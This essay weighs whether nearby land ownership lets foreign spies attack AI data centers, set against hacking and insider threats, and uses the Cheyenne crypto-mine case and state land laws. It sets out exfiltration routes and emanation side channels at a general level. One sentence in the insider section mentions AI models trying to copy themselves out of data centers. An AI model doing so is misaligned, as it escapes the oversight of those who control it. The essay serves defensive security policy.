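# Does Physical Proximity Still Matter for Espionage Against AI Data Centers?

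## What an AI data center holds and how spies can reach it

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, filled with the specialized chips that train and run AI models. The sites that do this for the most advanced models (compute sites, for short) are likely targets for foreign intelligence services. In the United States, concern about them has merged with an older concern about foreigners buying land near military bases. Federal officials review some of those purchases, and a number of states forbid certain foreign buyers. People who defend these rules as protection for compute sites assume that a spy gains something by being close. It is unclear how much, since hackers can work from another continent and employees can carry secrets out themselves.

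The sites are very large. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the biggest one in operation is a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses chips owned by Amazon. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the campus has cost $39.3 billion so far and projects a cost of $72.9 billion by early 2028.

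### What a foreign service could want

The obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both are 2023 models, and those costs are small next to a $39 billion campus. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and needs only the chips to run the model and its basic design, which is harder to protect than the weights and which the thief might work out from them anyway.

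Weights are also awkward to steal because the files run to terabytes. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich note that nobody can memorize such a file and that moving it out unnoticed is hard. Encryption keys, the secret numbers that lock and unlock data, are much smaller. A link that carried a thousand bits a second would need about 250 years to move one terabyte but about a quarter of a second to move a 256-bit key. This difference matters to a spy trying to pick up faint signals from outside a building. However, a key is useful only if the spy can also get the data it locks.

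Algorithmic methods, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train, are small too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND report, cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to turn a stolen method into a working model, but the method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Experts consulted for the report thought that some of the most important methods could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Researchers take these ideas with them to offices, homes and conference hotels, so a spy who wants methods may care more about being near the researchers than near the chips.

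A data center also holds its customers' data. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists concentrated sensitive data among the reasons foreign adversaries find US data centers attractive, along with their export-controlled chips and the control systems an intruder could manipulate. The value of the data depends on the customers. The Japan Times (2023) reported that one Microsoft data center in Cheyenne, Wyoming, supported the Pentagon.

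A rival government might also want to know how much computing power a company has and when more will come online. Much of this is nearly public. Epoch AI builds its estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and reports that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. For New Carlisle, an air quality permit from May 2026 supplied the power figure for the next fourteen buildings. It is much harder for outsiders to learn what the chips are doing on a given day, such as whether a major training run has begun.

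Finally, a foreign service may want to stop the work or spoil it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises the possibility that adversaries could target data centers simply to harm a rival. A subtler attacker would leave the site running and corrupt the model in training, which FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) counts among the most serious events a training site could suffer. Security engineers classify theft, tampering and shutdown as failures of confidentiality, integrity and availability, respectively. Most of the argument about spies near data centers concerns confidentiality, but availability could turn out to be the stronger reason to keep strangers away from a site.

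### Four ways in

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 techniques for stealing model weights, in nine categories. Four routes are enough to examine whether proximity matters. They match the four kinds of protection that the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* names: cyber, insider, supply chain and physical.

**Remote intrusion** means breaking into computers over a network, from anywhere in the world. IAPS notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have entered critical US networks and stayed undetected for months or even years. The bluntest defense is an air gap, which means the system has no network connection to the outside world. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most sensitive AI systems, calls for one. A company that sells access to its models over the internet can't easily air-gap the machines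 that serve customers.

**Insiders** are people with authorized access who steal, leak or sabotage. They include researchers, executives and the contractors who replace broken servers. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. A foreign intelligence service can recruit an insider at a conference abroad or through family at home, so the recruiter may never go near the site. Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the data center as a distinct kind of insider threat.

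**Tampering with supplied equipment** happens before it reaches the site. Many people handle the chips, cables, cooling and power systems along the way, and IAPS considers parts made in China especially risky. The tampering can take place on another continent, although someone may still have to collect the information the altered part leaks.

**Close access** is an intelligence operation that needs people or equipment physically near the target. "Near" can mean touching the server, renting a rack in the same room, parking a van outside the fence or putting an antenna on a farm a mile away. An argument that holds at one of these distances may fail at another.

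Close access is of interest partly because working electronics give off unintended radio, magnetic, acoustic and power-line signals, known as emanations. Emanations that reveal something about the data inside are one kind of side channel, which is any leak of information through how a machine runs, including its timing and power use. A covert channel is a hidden signal that software or hardware already planted inside the target sends out on purpose. TEMPEST is the US government and NATO name for the study of emanations and the protections against them. The draft from Thiergart and colleagues includes TEMPEST shielding, but FAI found that current data center standards rarely recommend adequate controls on emanations outside classified settings.

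The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which 61 percent of industry professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40 percent in 2024. The think tank counts theft and local damage as physical attacks, along with espionage, so the survey is weak evidence about spies in particular.

Real operations tend to combine routes. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the US National Security Agency, describes how Soviet intelligence hid devices in sixteen electric typewriters used at the American embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad, probably while Soviet customs had the machines. The devices picked up what secretaries typed and radioed it to a listening post nearby. This went on for about eight years, until American technicians shipped the embassy's equipment home and x-rayed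 it in 1984. The operation depended on both tampering to get the devices inside and a nearby post to receive their signals.

Maneki reports no sign that any American helped, but engineers estimated that a skilled technician could fit one of the devices in half an hour, so an insider could have installed them instead of customs. The comparison with an American compute site is limited because the Soviets were in their own country and could put a listening post wherever they liked. A foreign service in Indiana would have to rent or buy property near the site, or park a vehicle there.

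### How capable the spy is

RAND's 2024 report also introduced five categories of attacker, ranked by operational capacity (OC), and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions. An OC1 operation is roughly one person with modest skills, a few days and $1,000. OC2 is one capable hacker with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider with far less money but real access. OC4 is a hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and state backing. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. OC5 is a thousand people, with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on one of the few targets their government cares about most. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these categories, so an SL3 system can likely thwart an OC3 operation. RAND defines SL5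 more cautiously, to mean only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations.

### Being near, owning land and being foreign

Arguments about land near compute sites often conflate being near a site, owning land near it, and being a national of a rival state. The three are easy to confuse because the best-known American case involved all of them. In June 2022 MineOne, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and majority-owned by Chinese nationals, bought land in Cheyenne less than a mile from a nuclear missile base and next to a Microsoft data center that supported the Pentagon. It then built a cryptocurrency mine there. The Japan Times reported that a Microsoft team warned the federal government that August that the location could let China "pursue full-spectrum intelligence collection operations". The team was describing spying that the location could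 make possible, not spying it had detected. President Biden ordered the company to sell the land in May 2024.

A spy can be near a site without owning any land. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, point to colocation, in which several companies rent space for their servers in one data center. They say it accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers worldwide and about a fifth of global computing capacity. A Chinese company could rent a rack in such a building, inches from other companies' machines. (New Carlisle seems to avoid this problem, since Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its only user.) A person can also own land near a site without ever going there. A Chinese citizen who buys a house in a Dallas suburb may have no connection to any government's spying, and an insider who sells secrets to Beijing may be an American whom no land law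 would affect.

The US restricts foreign land purchases through federal review of individual deals and state bans on categories of buyers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a federal interagency committee, reviews foreign investments and some foreign land purchases for security risk, and the president can block or undo a deal. CFIUS can act only on deals it knows about. Morrison Foerster's *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base* reports that neither MineOne nor the seller told the committee about the Cheyenne purchase, and that it found out from a public tip, reportedly Microsoft's. Among the state bans, Texas Senate Bill 17 restricts property purchases by certain people and entities connected to designated foreign adversaries, according to Davidson (2026) in *AG wants stronger rules to protect Texas land from China*.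 The federal and state systems can overlap. In a case about energy rather than land, a federal appeals court held that federal regulations do not override a Texas law that blocks investments from China and some other countries, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Says Texas Can Block China-Linked Energy Deal*.

### Three positions

Shah and Feldman, among others, argue that an adversary beside a compute site can collect secrets, tamper with equipment or prepare sabotage, and that governments should keep adversaries away. Skeptics reply that hacking and insiders matter more, which would make land restrictions mostly a way to signal resolve. Critics of the restrictions argue that they affect far too many people and discriminate against Chinese Americans. The Star's *Chinese Texans hope Democratic wins will overturn Senate Bill 17 property restrictions* (2026) reports that some Chinese immigrants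 in Texas now hope newly elected Democrats will repeal or weaken the law.

This dispute is partly about values, but much of it is about facts. People who believe in the danger and those who doubt it disagree about what a receiver outside the fence can pick up from a modern compute site, which routes spies have used in known cases, whether better computer security would make spies more likely to target the site itself, and whether a saboteur needs a base nearby. The case made by critics of the laws depends more on whether the laws block the kinds of access a spy would use, and on how many of the people the laws stop pose any risk.

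## The case that nearby adversaries are a threat

People who want to keep adversaries away from compute sites have borrowed most of their argument from the defense of military bases. One of the best known, David Feith, worked on China policy at the State Department in Donald Trump's first term and on the National Security Council until April 2025. He told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026, in testimony titled *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, that the security perimeter of America's most sensitive facilities "must now extend well beyond the fence line". He argued that nearby farms, warehouses and commercial buildings can matter as much to a base's security as its gates and guards.

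Many officials agree that nearby adversaries are a threat. USDA's *Farm Security is National Security* (2025), which announced a plan to curb foreign ownership of farmland, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that foreign-owned land near bases "poses a serious threat to our national security". In May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) voted 14–3 for a bill that includes a review of real estate deals near intelligence facilities. At the end of July, Senator Bernie Moreno asked the Treasury Department to review a Chinese solar company's plan to move into a building about 13 miles from an Air Force base in Ohio, according to IANS's *Chinese firm near US air base draws scrutiny* (2026). All three examples concern military or intelligence sites, so applying them to AI data centers requires further argument.

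### How the argument works

The argument starts with China's interest in AI companies. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the same House hearing that if you are China's Ministry of State Security today, "you're looking at frontier model companies". Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that other former officials at the hearing also thought American counterintelligence had fallen behind.

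A Chinese company that buys a warehouse could pose a threat even if it has no spies on its staff. Feith said in an interview for CBS News' *How China could use U.S. farmland to attack America* that Chinese law obliges companies, even those based abroad, to share data and help with intelligence work if the government asks. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) applies this point to companies with no ties to the Communist Party. If this is right, a buyer's good intentions today are not very reassuring, because Beijing can require its help later.

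Feith told CBS that a hostile actor could do enormous damage with "access just to a shipping container or two". A nearby property mainly gives a spy time. A van parked by a fence will attract attention after a few days, but a business can stay for years, with its own power supply, deliveries and locked rooms. Its employees have an ordinary reason to be there, and over months they can learn when shifts change and which contractors come and go. They might also meet people who work at the data center, which could help a foreign service recruit an insider.

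An adversary could also use a nearby property to receive signals, as the Soviets did at their listening post in Moscow. A device planted inside an air-gapped compute site might need a nearby receiver too. The property could also be a base for a later attack. Feith's example is Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, in which Ukraine secretly trucked about 117 small drones deep into Russia and used them against bombers at four airfields.

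Michael Lucci runs State Armor, a group that helps state governments counter Chinese influence. In *Subnational influence operations and state government responses*, Lucci (2026) gave a House committee examples of what he calls "pre-positioning". A former Chinese army officer bought about 140,000 acres near Laughlin Air Force Base in Texas. Fufeng Group, a Chinese agricultural company, planned a corn mill 12 miles from Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, and the Air Force told a senator that the project was a significant threat to national security. A couple with alleged ties to Chinese intelligence owned a trailer park that shares a fence with Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, home of the B-2 bomber.

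Lucci doesn't report that anyone caught these owners collecting intelligence. He says his group has seen dozens of similar stories and hasn't investigated some of them enough to form an opinion. He concedes that farmland is poor cover, because Americans can see where the Chinese owners are and generally what they are doing. He worries more about industrial sites because they offer concealment and access to infrastructure.

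Supporters have a reply to the lack of proven cases. Listening to a signal leaves no trace on the target's network, so the victim may never find out. The bugged typewriters in Moscow went unnoticed for years. Companies may also keep quiet about what they do find. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes how consultants at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, heard from officials and data center operators about an attack on a major American company's AI data center in which someone stole intellectual property. (Perrigo doesn't say how the thieves got in, so this is evidence of secrecy and not of close access.)

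This reply is right about single sites but weaker for the country as a whole. Suppose one in ten nearby spying operations eventually becomes public. An investigator who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain warehouse is a listening post, and then hears nothing, should lower that estimate only to about 47 percent. But if there had been twenty such operations, the chance that none became public would be about 12 percent, so the silence is somewhat better evidence that China isn't doing this everywhere.

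### The Cheyenne mine

The one well-documented case involving a data center is MineOne's 12-acre cryptocurrency mine in Cheyenne. A cryptocurrency mine is a warehouse full of computers that earn new coins by processing transactions. *Feds Cite National Security Concerns Over Wyo. Bitcoin Miners* (Wolfson, 2023) quotes from the 16-page warning Microsoft sent to CFIUS about its new neighbor.

Microsoft wrote that it had "no direct indications of malicious activities by this entity", but it was worried about the computing power of a mine that size and about "an unidentified number of Chinese nationals in direct proximity" to its data center and the missile base. Neither is strong evidence of spying. Bitcoin machines are built for one kind of calculation and are little use for others, and a worker's nationality doesn't show what the worker is doing. A better reason to worry is that other equipment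 would be easy to hide in a big building that uses a lot of power and is full of foreign electronics.

Li Jiaming, president of Bit Origin, one of the companies tied to the mine, told the New York Times that investors chose the site because the local utility had agreed to supply it with power. This is plausible, since data centers and Bitcoin mines both need plenty of electricity and will sometimes be built near each other. *Across U.S., Chinese Bitcoin Mines Draw National Security Scrutiny* (Dance and Forsythe, 2023), the newspaper's investigation, found no link between the mine's owners and the Chinese government.

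They did find some odd details. Bitmain, which had a role in the Cheyenne mine, is the Chinese company that dominates the market for mining machines. It exported its machines through a subsidiary whose address was a Communist Party guesthouse. An employee said local governments lend such addresses to new companies, but fewer than 150 of China's millions of companies use one. Wolfson adds that a second company, run by a Party member, bought another plot near the data center and sold land to the group that had worried Microsoft.

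President Biden's order of May 13, 2024, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads by MineOne* (Federal Register, 2024), cites credible evidence that the owners "might take action that threatens to impair the national security", though Biden didn't accuse anyone of spying. The two reasons it gives for the threat are that the land was close to the missile base and that some of the equipment was foreign-sourced and "potentially capable of facilitating surveillance and espionage activities".

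He didn't mention Microsoft's data center either. He may have left it out because of the law, not because officials thought it was safe. CSIS's *Deconstructing Biden's Prohibition of a Wyoming Real Estate Transaction* explains that CFIUS could review the purchase because the land was within a mile of a listed military installation, and couldn't have done so if the land had been a mile farther away. Either way, the best-known case of a data center with a suspicious neighbor includes no official finding about the data center.

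The order required more than a change of owner. Five days earlier, MineOne had announced that it would sell the property to CleanSpark, an American mining company. Biden still ordered MineOne to remove its equipment and everything it had built, including anything underground, within 90 days, which suggests that officials worried about what the company might leave behind. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement on the President's Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne* (2024) says that CFIUS could find no safeguards it could verify and monitor. CSIS also points out that Biden wanted to look tougher on China than Trump in an election year.

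Neither the order nor the Treasury statement identifies the equipment, explains what it could pick up, or says whether anyone had used it to spy. Ten weeks later, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Paul Rosen, the Treasury official who ran CFIUS, whether the machines could have been used to spy on the base. According to her office's *At Hearing, Warren Calls for Strong Anti-Money Laundering Protections* (2024), Rosen answered that he was limited in what he could say and offered only a "generalized concern" about sophisticated equipment near sensitive facilities. Warren replied, "Foreign adversaries are using cryptomines to spy on U.S. military operations," although Rosen had said only that such spying was possible.

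Some people in the industry suspected other motives, but this matters less because CFIUS did its own investigation after the tip. Fortune (2024) reports that the investor Nic Carter thought competing data centers were a likelier source of the alarm.

### Crypto mines as listening posts

Feith thinks Cheyenne is part of a larger problem. He told CBS that crypto mines are "effectively enormous and enormously powerful data centers", that they are often near sensitive military sites, and that the first threat they pose is intelligence collection. The Senate Intelligence Committee also warned in 2025 that mines near bases give China a chance to pursue "a full suite of intelligence collection activities". It told intelligence agencies to work with law enforcement to shut down any Chinese mines that threaten national security.

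The committee was also worried about the mining machines, which it says Bitmain staff in China can control remotely. It cites a back door that researchers found in 2017. If they can, a mine could put Chinese-controlled equipment next to a base without any spy having to go there. However, controlling a machine remotely is very different from using it to pick up signals from the building next door, and the committee gives no evidence that mining machines can do the latter. The Wire China's *China Hawks Dig In to Bitcoin Mining* (2025) found little evidence that China could use its involvement in American mining for nefarious purposes.

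If the machines are the danger, it also isn't clear why the owner's nationality should matter so much. CNAS's *Chinese Maker of Bitcoin-Mining Machines Is a Security Threat, Says Expert* (2025) mentions that Bitmain sold 16,000 machines to a venture backed by two of President Trump's sons. Those machines would carry the same risk as identical ones in a Chinese-owned mine.

Dance and Forsythe identified Chinese-owned or Chinese-run mines in at least 12 states. With that many mines, some will be near bases by chance. Showing that Chinese owners are seeking out sensitive sites would require comparing how often their mines are near bases with how often American-owned mines are. Feith's testimony doesn't include this comparison.

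### A tenant one rack away

Shah and Feldman's colocation scenario avoids some of these problems because the neighbor is already inside the building. Shah is a former Commerce Department official, and Feldman is a law student who built AI tools for federal agencies. They point out that workers in shared data centers swap servers all the time, and that many are local contractors on short-term jobs. A regular tenant or technician could get past the keycards and cameras, then leave surveillance gear nearby or replace a part with an altered one. They think this would take even a sophisticated adversary much less effort than a complicated hack.

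Shah and Feldman are most concerned about Southeast Asia, where Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions of dollars on data centers and American companies are looking for space in the same markets. Space is so scarce that tenants take what they can get, and landlords rarely say who else is in the building. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required safeguards such as keeping model weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead. They want minimum standards for who and what can enter data centers that host sensitive AI projects, and they think AI companies should at least find out who their neighbors are.

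This is the least physically demanding version of the proximity argument, because the attacker doesn't have to pick up a faint signal from across a field. But Shah and Feldman give no example of a tenant stealing from a neighbor this way, and no figures to support the claim that it is easier than hacking. Some of the risks they list, such as software flaws that let one customer see another's data, don't always require the attacker to be in the building. The argument applies best where an AI company rents part of a building, perhaps to serve customers abroad, and keeps a copy of its weights there.

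### What has to be true

The argument holds only if China is both able and willing to use the company next door. The law gives it the power to ask, but this doesn't show that it asks crypto miners or corn millers to spy. Dance told Texas Standard that the mines' complex ownership makes it unclear how close the owners are to the Chinese government. A careful intelligence service might also prefer a front company with no visible link to China, and the threat would then come from that company rather than the openly Chinese neighbor.

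The case also depends on whether a compute site can reasonably be treated like a military base. Much of what a spy wants to know about an air base happens outdoors, where bombers take off and crews load them, but the valuable things at a compute site are inside its machines. Feith lists the main threats to AI companies as remote intrusion, insiders and distillation, which means training a rival model on the outputs of an American one. None of these requires nearby land. In his testimony, he treats large data centers mostly as a danger to the power grid.

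Being close must give a spy enough to justify the trouble. A hacker abroad can try many targets and is unlikely to be arrested, while a neighbor has to buy or rent property, put a name on the paperwork and wait beside one target. Microsoft reported the Cheyenne mine about two months after the purchase, but almost two more years passed before Biden ordered the owners out. If the mine was a listening post, the owners had a long time to use it.

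The case for a threat from nearby property also depends on a long stay being more useful than a short visit. Feith mentions a Chinese national who pleaded guilty in 2026 after repeatedly photographing the perimeter and equipment at Whiteman, but taking photographs from outside a fence doesn't require owning property. Property helps more if the spy needs bulky equipment or has to listen for months.

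Finally, the argument depends on the lack of known cases being weak evidence against a threat. This premise applies equally to every neighbor, so it doesn't help officials decide which ones to remove. Officials had an unusual chance to check for spying in Cheyenne, because Biden's order let them inspect the site and copy the company's records. Finding surveillance equipment would have helped the government's case, although officials might have kept the discovery secret to avoid revealing how much they knew.

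## The case that hacking and insiders matter more

Stewart Baker, a former Homeland Security official, ran his department's part in CFIUS reviews, which judge whether foreign purchases are dangerous. In Reason's *China's Purchases of U.S. Land Stoke Bipartisan Panic*, he accepts that someone at the corn mill Fufeng planned near Grand Forks could have intercepted the air base's communications, and that spies have done this before. But he said "you probably don't have to buy a farm to do that."

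Sella Nevo's team at RAND wrote the 2024 report on stealing model weights. In a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo takes leaked signals seriously, but many of the attacks that worry him don't require anyone to be near the target.

Baker wasn't discussing data centers, and Nevo wasn't discussing land. Skeptics of land restrictions around compute sites usually combine a claim about cost (hackers and insiders can steal more for less) with a claim about politics (the restrictions mainly show resolve). These claims are separate, because land near a compute site could be nearly useless to a spy even if every legislator who wants to restrict it is sincere.

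### Why hacking is cheaper

A foreign service can reuse a hacking tool. RAND's 2024 report gives the example of a web browser flaw that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. If a government uses it against fifty companies, the cost is $10,000 per company. RAND argues that people underestimate state hackers when they add up what an attack would cost from scratch, because a state has already paid for most of it. But each use of a tool gives defenders another chance to discover it and fix the flaw.

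China also gets some of its hacking tools very cheaply. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese regulations require researchers and companies with any presence in China to report software flaws to the government, which passes them on to its hackers. He also called the software behind AI models "shockingly insecure", which he blamed partly on companies rushing to release products.

One successful hack can reach many targets. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, hackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service compromised a single software supplier. Nevo says this gave them a way into 18,000 organizations, of which they chose to exploit more than 200, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. They went undetected for about 14 months. A single property purchase probably couldn't put a spy next to 200 comparable targets.

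Hacking is also safer for the people who do it. They can work from a country that won't hand them over, and their government can deny knowing them. If the target notices them, they lose their access and perhaps a tool, but they can try again another way. If the FBI discovers a listening post, it may find equipment, records and people it can arrest. The intelligence service behind it would also lose the property, as MineOne did in Cheyenne, and have to start again with a new front company.

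A hacker who wants model weights also has the big advantage of being able to use the target's own network connections, which a spy outside the fence can't do. A link that carries a billion bits a second can move a terabyte in a little over two hours. A careful thief would go more slowly to avoid attention, but that matters little given enough time. Someone who stayed hidden for 14 months, as the SolarWinds hackers did, could move a terabyte at an average of about 220,000 bits a second, which is slower than a typical home broadband connection from twenty years ago.

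However, defenders can make this harder. For its fourth security level, RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines storing the weights, and IAPS considers weights "uniquely defensible" because they are so large. Cutting these machines off from outside networks would take away much of the hacker's advantage. The argument from cost is therefore weaker for the most protected sites than for companies with ordinary security.

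### What insiders can do that neighbors can't

An insider already has a badge and a password, so many of the defenses that stop strangers don't apply. Insiders also understand what they are taking. A researcher knows which files matter, which experiments failed and why the team made a strange choice in the code. Someone who intercepts a signal from a machine has to work out what it means, and even then lacks the researcher's knowledge of the project.

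Nevo uses a simple calculation to show how hard insider leaks are to prevent. Suppose a chief executive gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98 percent sure, for each employee, that they would never leak the weights. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, so there is almost a two-thirds chance of a leak.

The 98 percent isn't a measured rate, and the calculation assumes that employees decide independently. But it shows why the number of people with access matters so much. With ten employees instead of fifty, the chance of a leak falls to about 18 percent. Keeping foreign buyers ten miles away doesn't change either number, unless they would have recruited one of the employees.

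Recruiting insiders is also risky, since an employee who receives an offer may report it, and the FBI can then use that employee to catch the recruiter. But a spy doesn't always have to recruit anyone, because employees sometimes give secrets away by accident. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues included such accidents in human intelligence, which they consistently treated as the top threat to algorithmic methods. They rated it highly feasible for all five levels of attacker, including amateurs.

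### Much of the value is somewhere else

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that AI companies have "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding. He wanted more government help to defend companies against industrial espionage.

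A few lines of code can be stored far from a compute site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list developers' hard drives, internal documents and collaboration tools among the places where valuable methods end up. A thief who had an employee's password, or happened to find a badly configured cloud account, could read those methods from anywhere.

Even the weights may be in several places. RAND considers five settings in which a company has to protect them, including training, research, internal use and the service it sells to customers. A thief needs only one copy and will presumably look for the least protected one. If that copy is in a rented data center in another state, restrictions on land around the company's main campus don't protect it.

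Being nearby can still help a spy steal methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six techniques to RAND's earlier list because they matter especially for methods, and three of them involve watching or listening to people at work. One is looking over someone's shoulder. But the place to do that is near the company's offices rather than the data center, and a spy could rent an apartment there.

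### Land restrictions as a show of resolve

The economist Nancy Qian makes the political argument most directly in Project Syndicate's *Banning China from Owning US Farmland Will Achieve Nothing*. She discusses a March 2023 Senate bill that would have stopped people and companies tied to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia from buying or leasing American farmland. Qian says the bill's main purpose "is political" and calls the ban "a low-cost way" to take advantage of the rivalry with China. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also finds "undoubtedly a symbolic dimension" in the state bills and laws.

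Politicians have obvious reasons to like these laws. A legislature can ban a purchase without spending much money, and the foreign citizens who lose most can't vote. Voters can picture a Chinese company buying a farm more easily than they can picture a flaw in a chip's software. A governor can take credit for a sale that the state blocked, while a company that prevents a hack usually has nothing to show anyone.

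The laws have supporters in both parties. Reason points out that Stacey Abrams, the Democratic candidate for governor of Georgia in 2022, attacked her Republican opponent over Chinese purchases of farmland. The Economist's *Why politicians are obsessed with mythical Chinese land grabs* (2024) reports that the number of states restricting foreign ownership had grown from 14 to 24. Just Security's *Alien-ating Asians in 21st-Century Land Laws* describes lawmakers, think tanks and industry groups working together to present land as a national security problem, which helps the idea spread from state to state.

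Land restrictions seem to be much easier to introduce than to pass. The Committee of 100 (2026), a Chinese American organization, counts 521 bills in Congress and 43 states since 2021. States have enacted 59 of them, or about one in nine, though some of the bills that failed were probably repeats of earlier ones.

### How to test the political claim

Nobody can observe legislators' motives directly, and many legislators probably want both to stop spies and to win votes. Still, a legislature that cared mostly about stopping spies would write a different law from one that cared mostly about looking tough, and officials would use it differently.

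A law against spying should identify the sites it protects and base its distances on what a spy could do from that far away. It should also cover rentals and front companies, which a spy can also use. A law meant to show resolve is more likely to name rival countries, use a round number of miles and concentrate on visible purchases such as farms. Some supporters of restrictions want the more careful kind. The Daily Signal's *China's Land Purchases in US Spark Outcry for Federal Solution* argues that restrictions should be "as narrow as possible to address genuine threats" and recommends that states consider reviewing individual deals instead of banning purchases outright.

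Florida chose a 10-mile buffer around military sites and critical infrastructure. According to the Committee of 100, people who sued over the law say the buffers cover so much of the state that they amount to a statewide ban for Chinese citizens. The signaling theory predicts such broad buffers, but a legislator who doesn't know how far away a spy can listen might also choose a generous distance. Gaps in a law are better evidence of signaling than its breadth, because a legislature that was really worried about spies would have little reason to ban the purchase of a building but allow a ten-year lease on it.

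The theory also predicts weak enforcement. If a law is mainly for show, most of its value comes when the governor signs it, and there is little reason to pay for investigators who can find out who really owns a company. The number of forced sales is a poor test because a law that scares spies away would also produce very few. A better test is to count the enforcement staff and the owners they investigate. According to CBS News, the Agriculture Department has promised harsher penalties for false reports about foreign-owned farmland. If it regularly imposes them, that would be evidence against the signaling theory.

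Officials who want to reduce spying should track whether the number of suspicious properties near sensitive sites falls. Announcing how many acres they have kept out of Chinese hands can show resolve, but acreage is a poor measure of spying because a listening post might need only one room.

Timing is another possible test of whether lawmakers were responding to headlines, but the evidence is mixed. The bill Qian criticized came a month after the US shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, which looks like a response to the news, since balloon surveillance doesn't require farmland. However, senators had introduced a similar farmland bill in January 2023, before the balloon incident, and Florida Governor Ron DeSantis was considering a ban that month too.

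*MSU study examines state legislation on foreign ownership of US farmland* (Ward, 2025) describes the largest study of these bills, in which Michigan State University researchers analyzed more than 140 state bills and the actions of 6,700 legislators. They found that national security concerns and political ideology explained the bills better than economic factors did. This is evidence against the idea that legislators are mostly trying to protect farmers from competition. But it doesn't show whether legislators sincerely fear spies or want to look tough on China, because either motive would produce this result.

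### Why a smaller threat may still be worth stopping

Supporters of land restrictions can accept almost all of the argument about cost and still reject its conclusion, because a government doesn't have to choose between stopping hackers and stopping neighbors. RAND warns that strong security against one category of attack does not protect a company from the others, so defenses have to be varied. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes sites that combine one-way network links with restricted physical access, which suggests that designers can address several threats in the same building.

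This is a good reply to anyone who thinks physical security is a waste of time. It supports land restrictions less, because a company can put up walls, shielding and guards without controlling who owns the land nearby. Skeptics would have a stronger case, though, if they showed that land laws take money or attention away from computer security, which neither Baker nor Qian does.

A small risk may also be worth reducing when the target is so valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hackers have a 30 percent chance of stealing a company's best model, insiders 20 percent and nearby spies 2 percent, all independent. The chance that someone steals the model is about 45 percent. Removing the nearby spies lowers it to 44 percent, while halving the hackers' chance of success lowers it to 33 percent. The company should worry about hackers first, but if the theft would do $10 billion of damage,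 removing the nearby spies is still worth about $110 million.

Nearby spies also matter more once the company has reduced the other threats. If it got the risks from hackers and insiders down to 1 percent each, removing the nearby spies would cut the remaining risk in half. But a land law won't remove all of them. One that stopped a tenth would be worth about $11 million in the first example, minus the costs to everyone else it stopped.

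Nobody knows the true value of the 2 percent figure. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about protections such as shielding against emanations, some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money. Those from intelligence mostly thought they were essential against foreign governments. They may know about operations that are still secret, or they may be used to protecting buildings where money is hardly a concern. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because, according to IAPS, AI chip designs are proprietary, which makes it hard for independent researchers to study leaks from the chips.

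Bryan Burack, then at the conservative Heritage Foundation, rejects the political claim that land restrictions are mostly theater. Burack (2024), *China's Land Grab*, says the threat is real and describes the push for restrictions as a grassroots response to "specific national security failures". He also points out that some states restrict foreign ownership in their constitutions, so these laws are not simply a product of the current rivalry with China.

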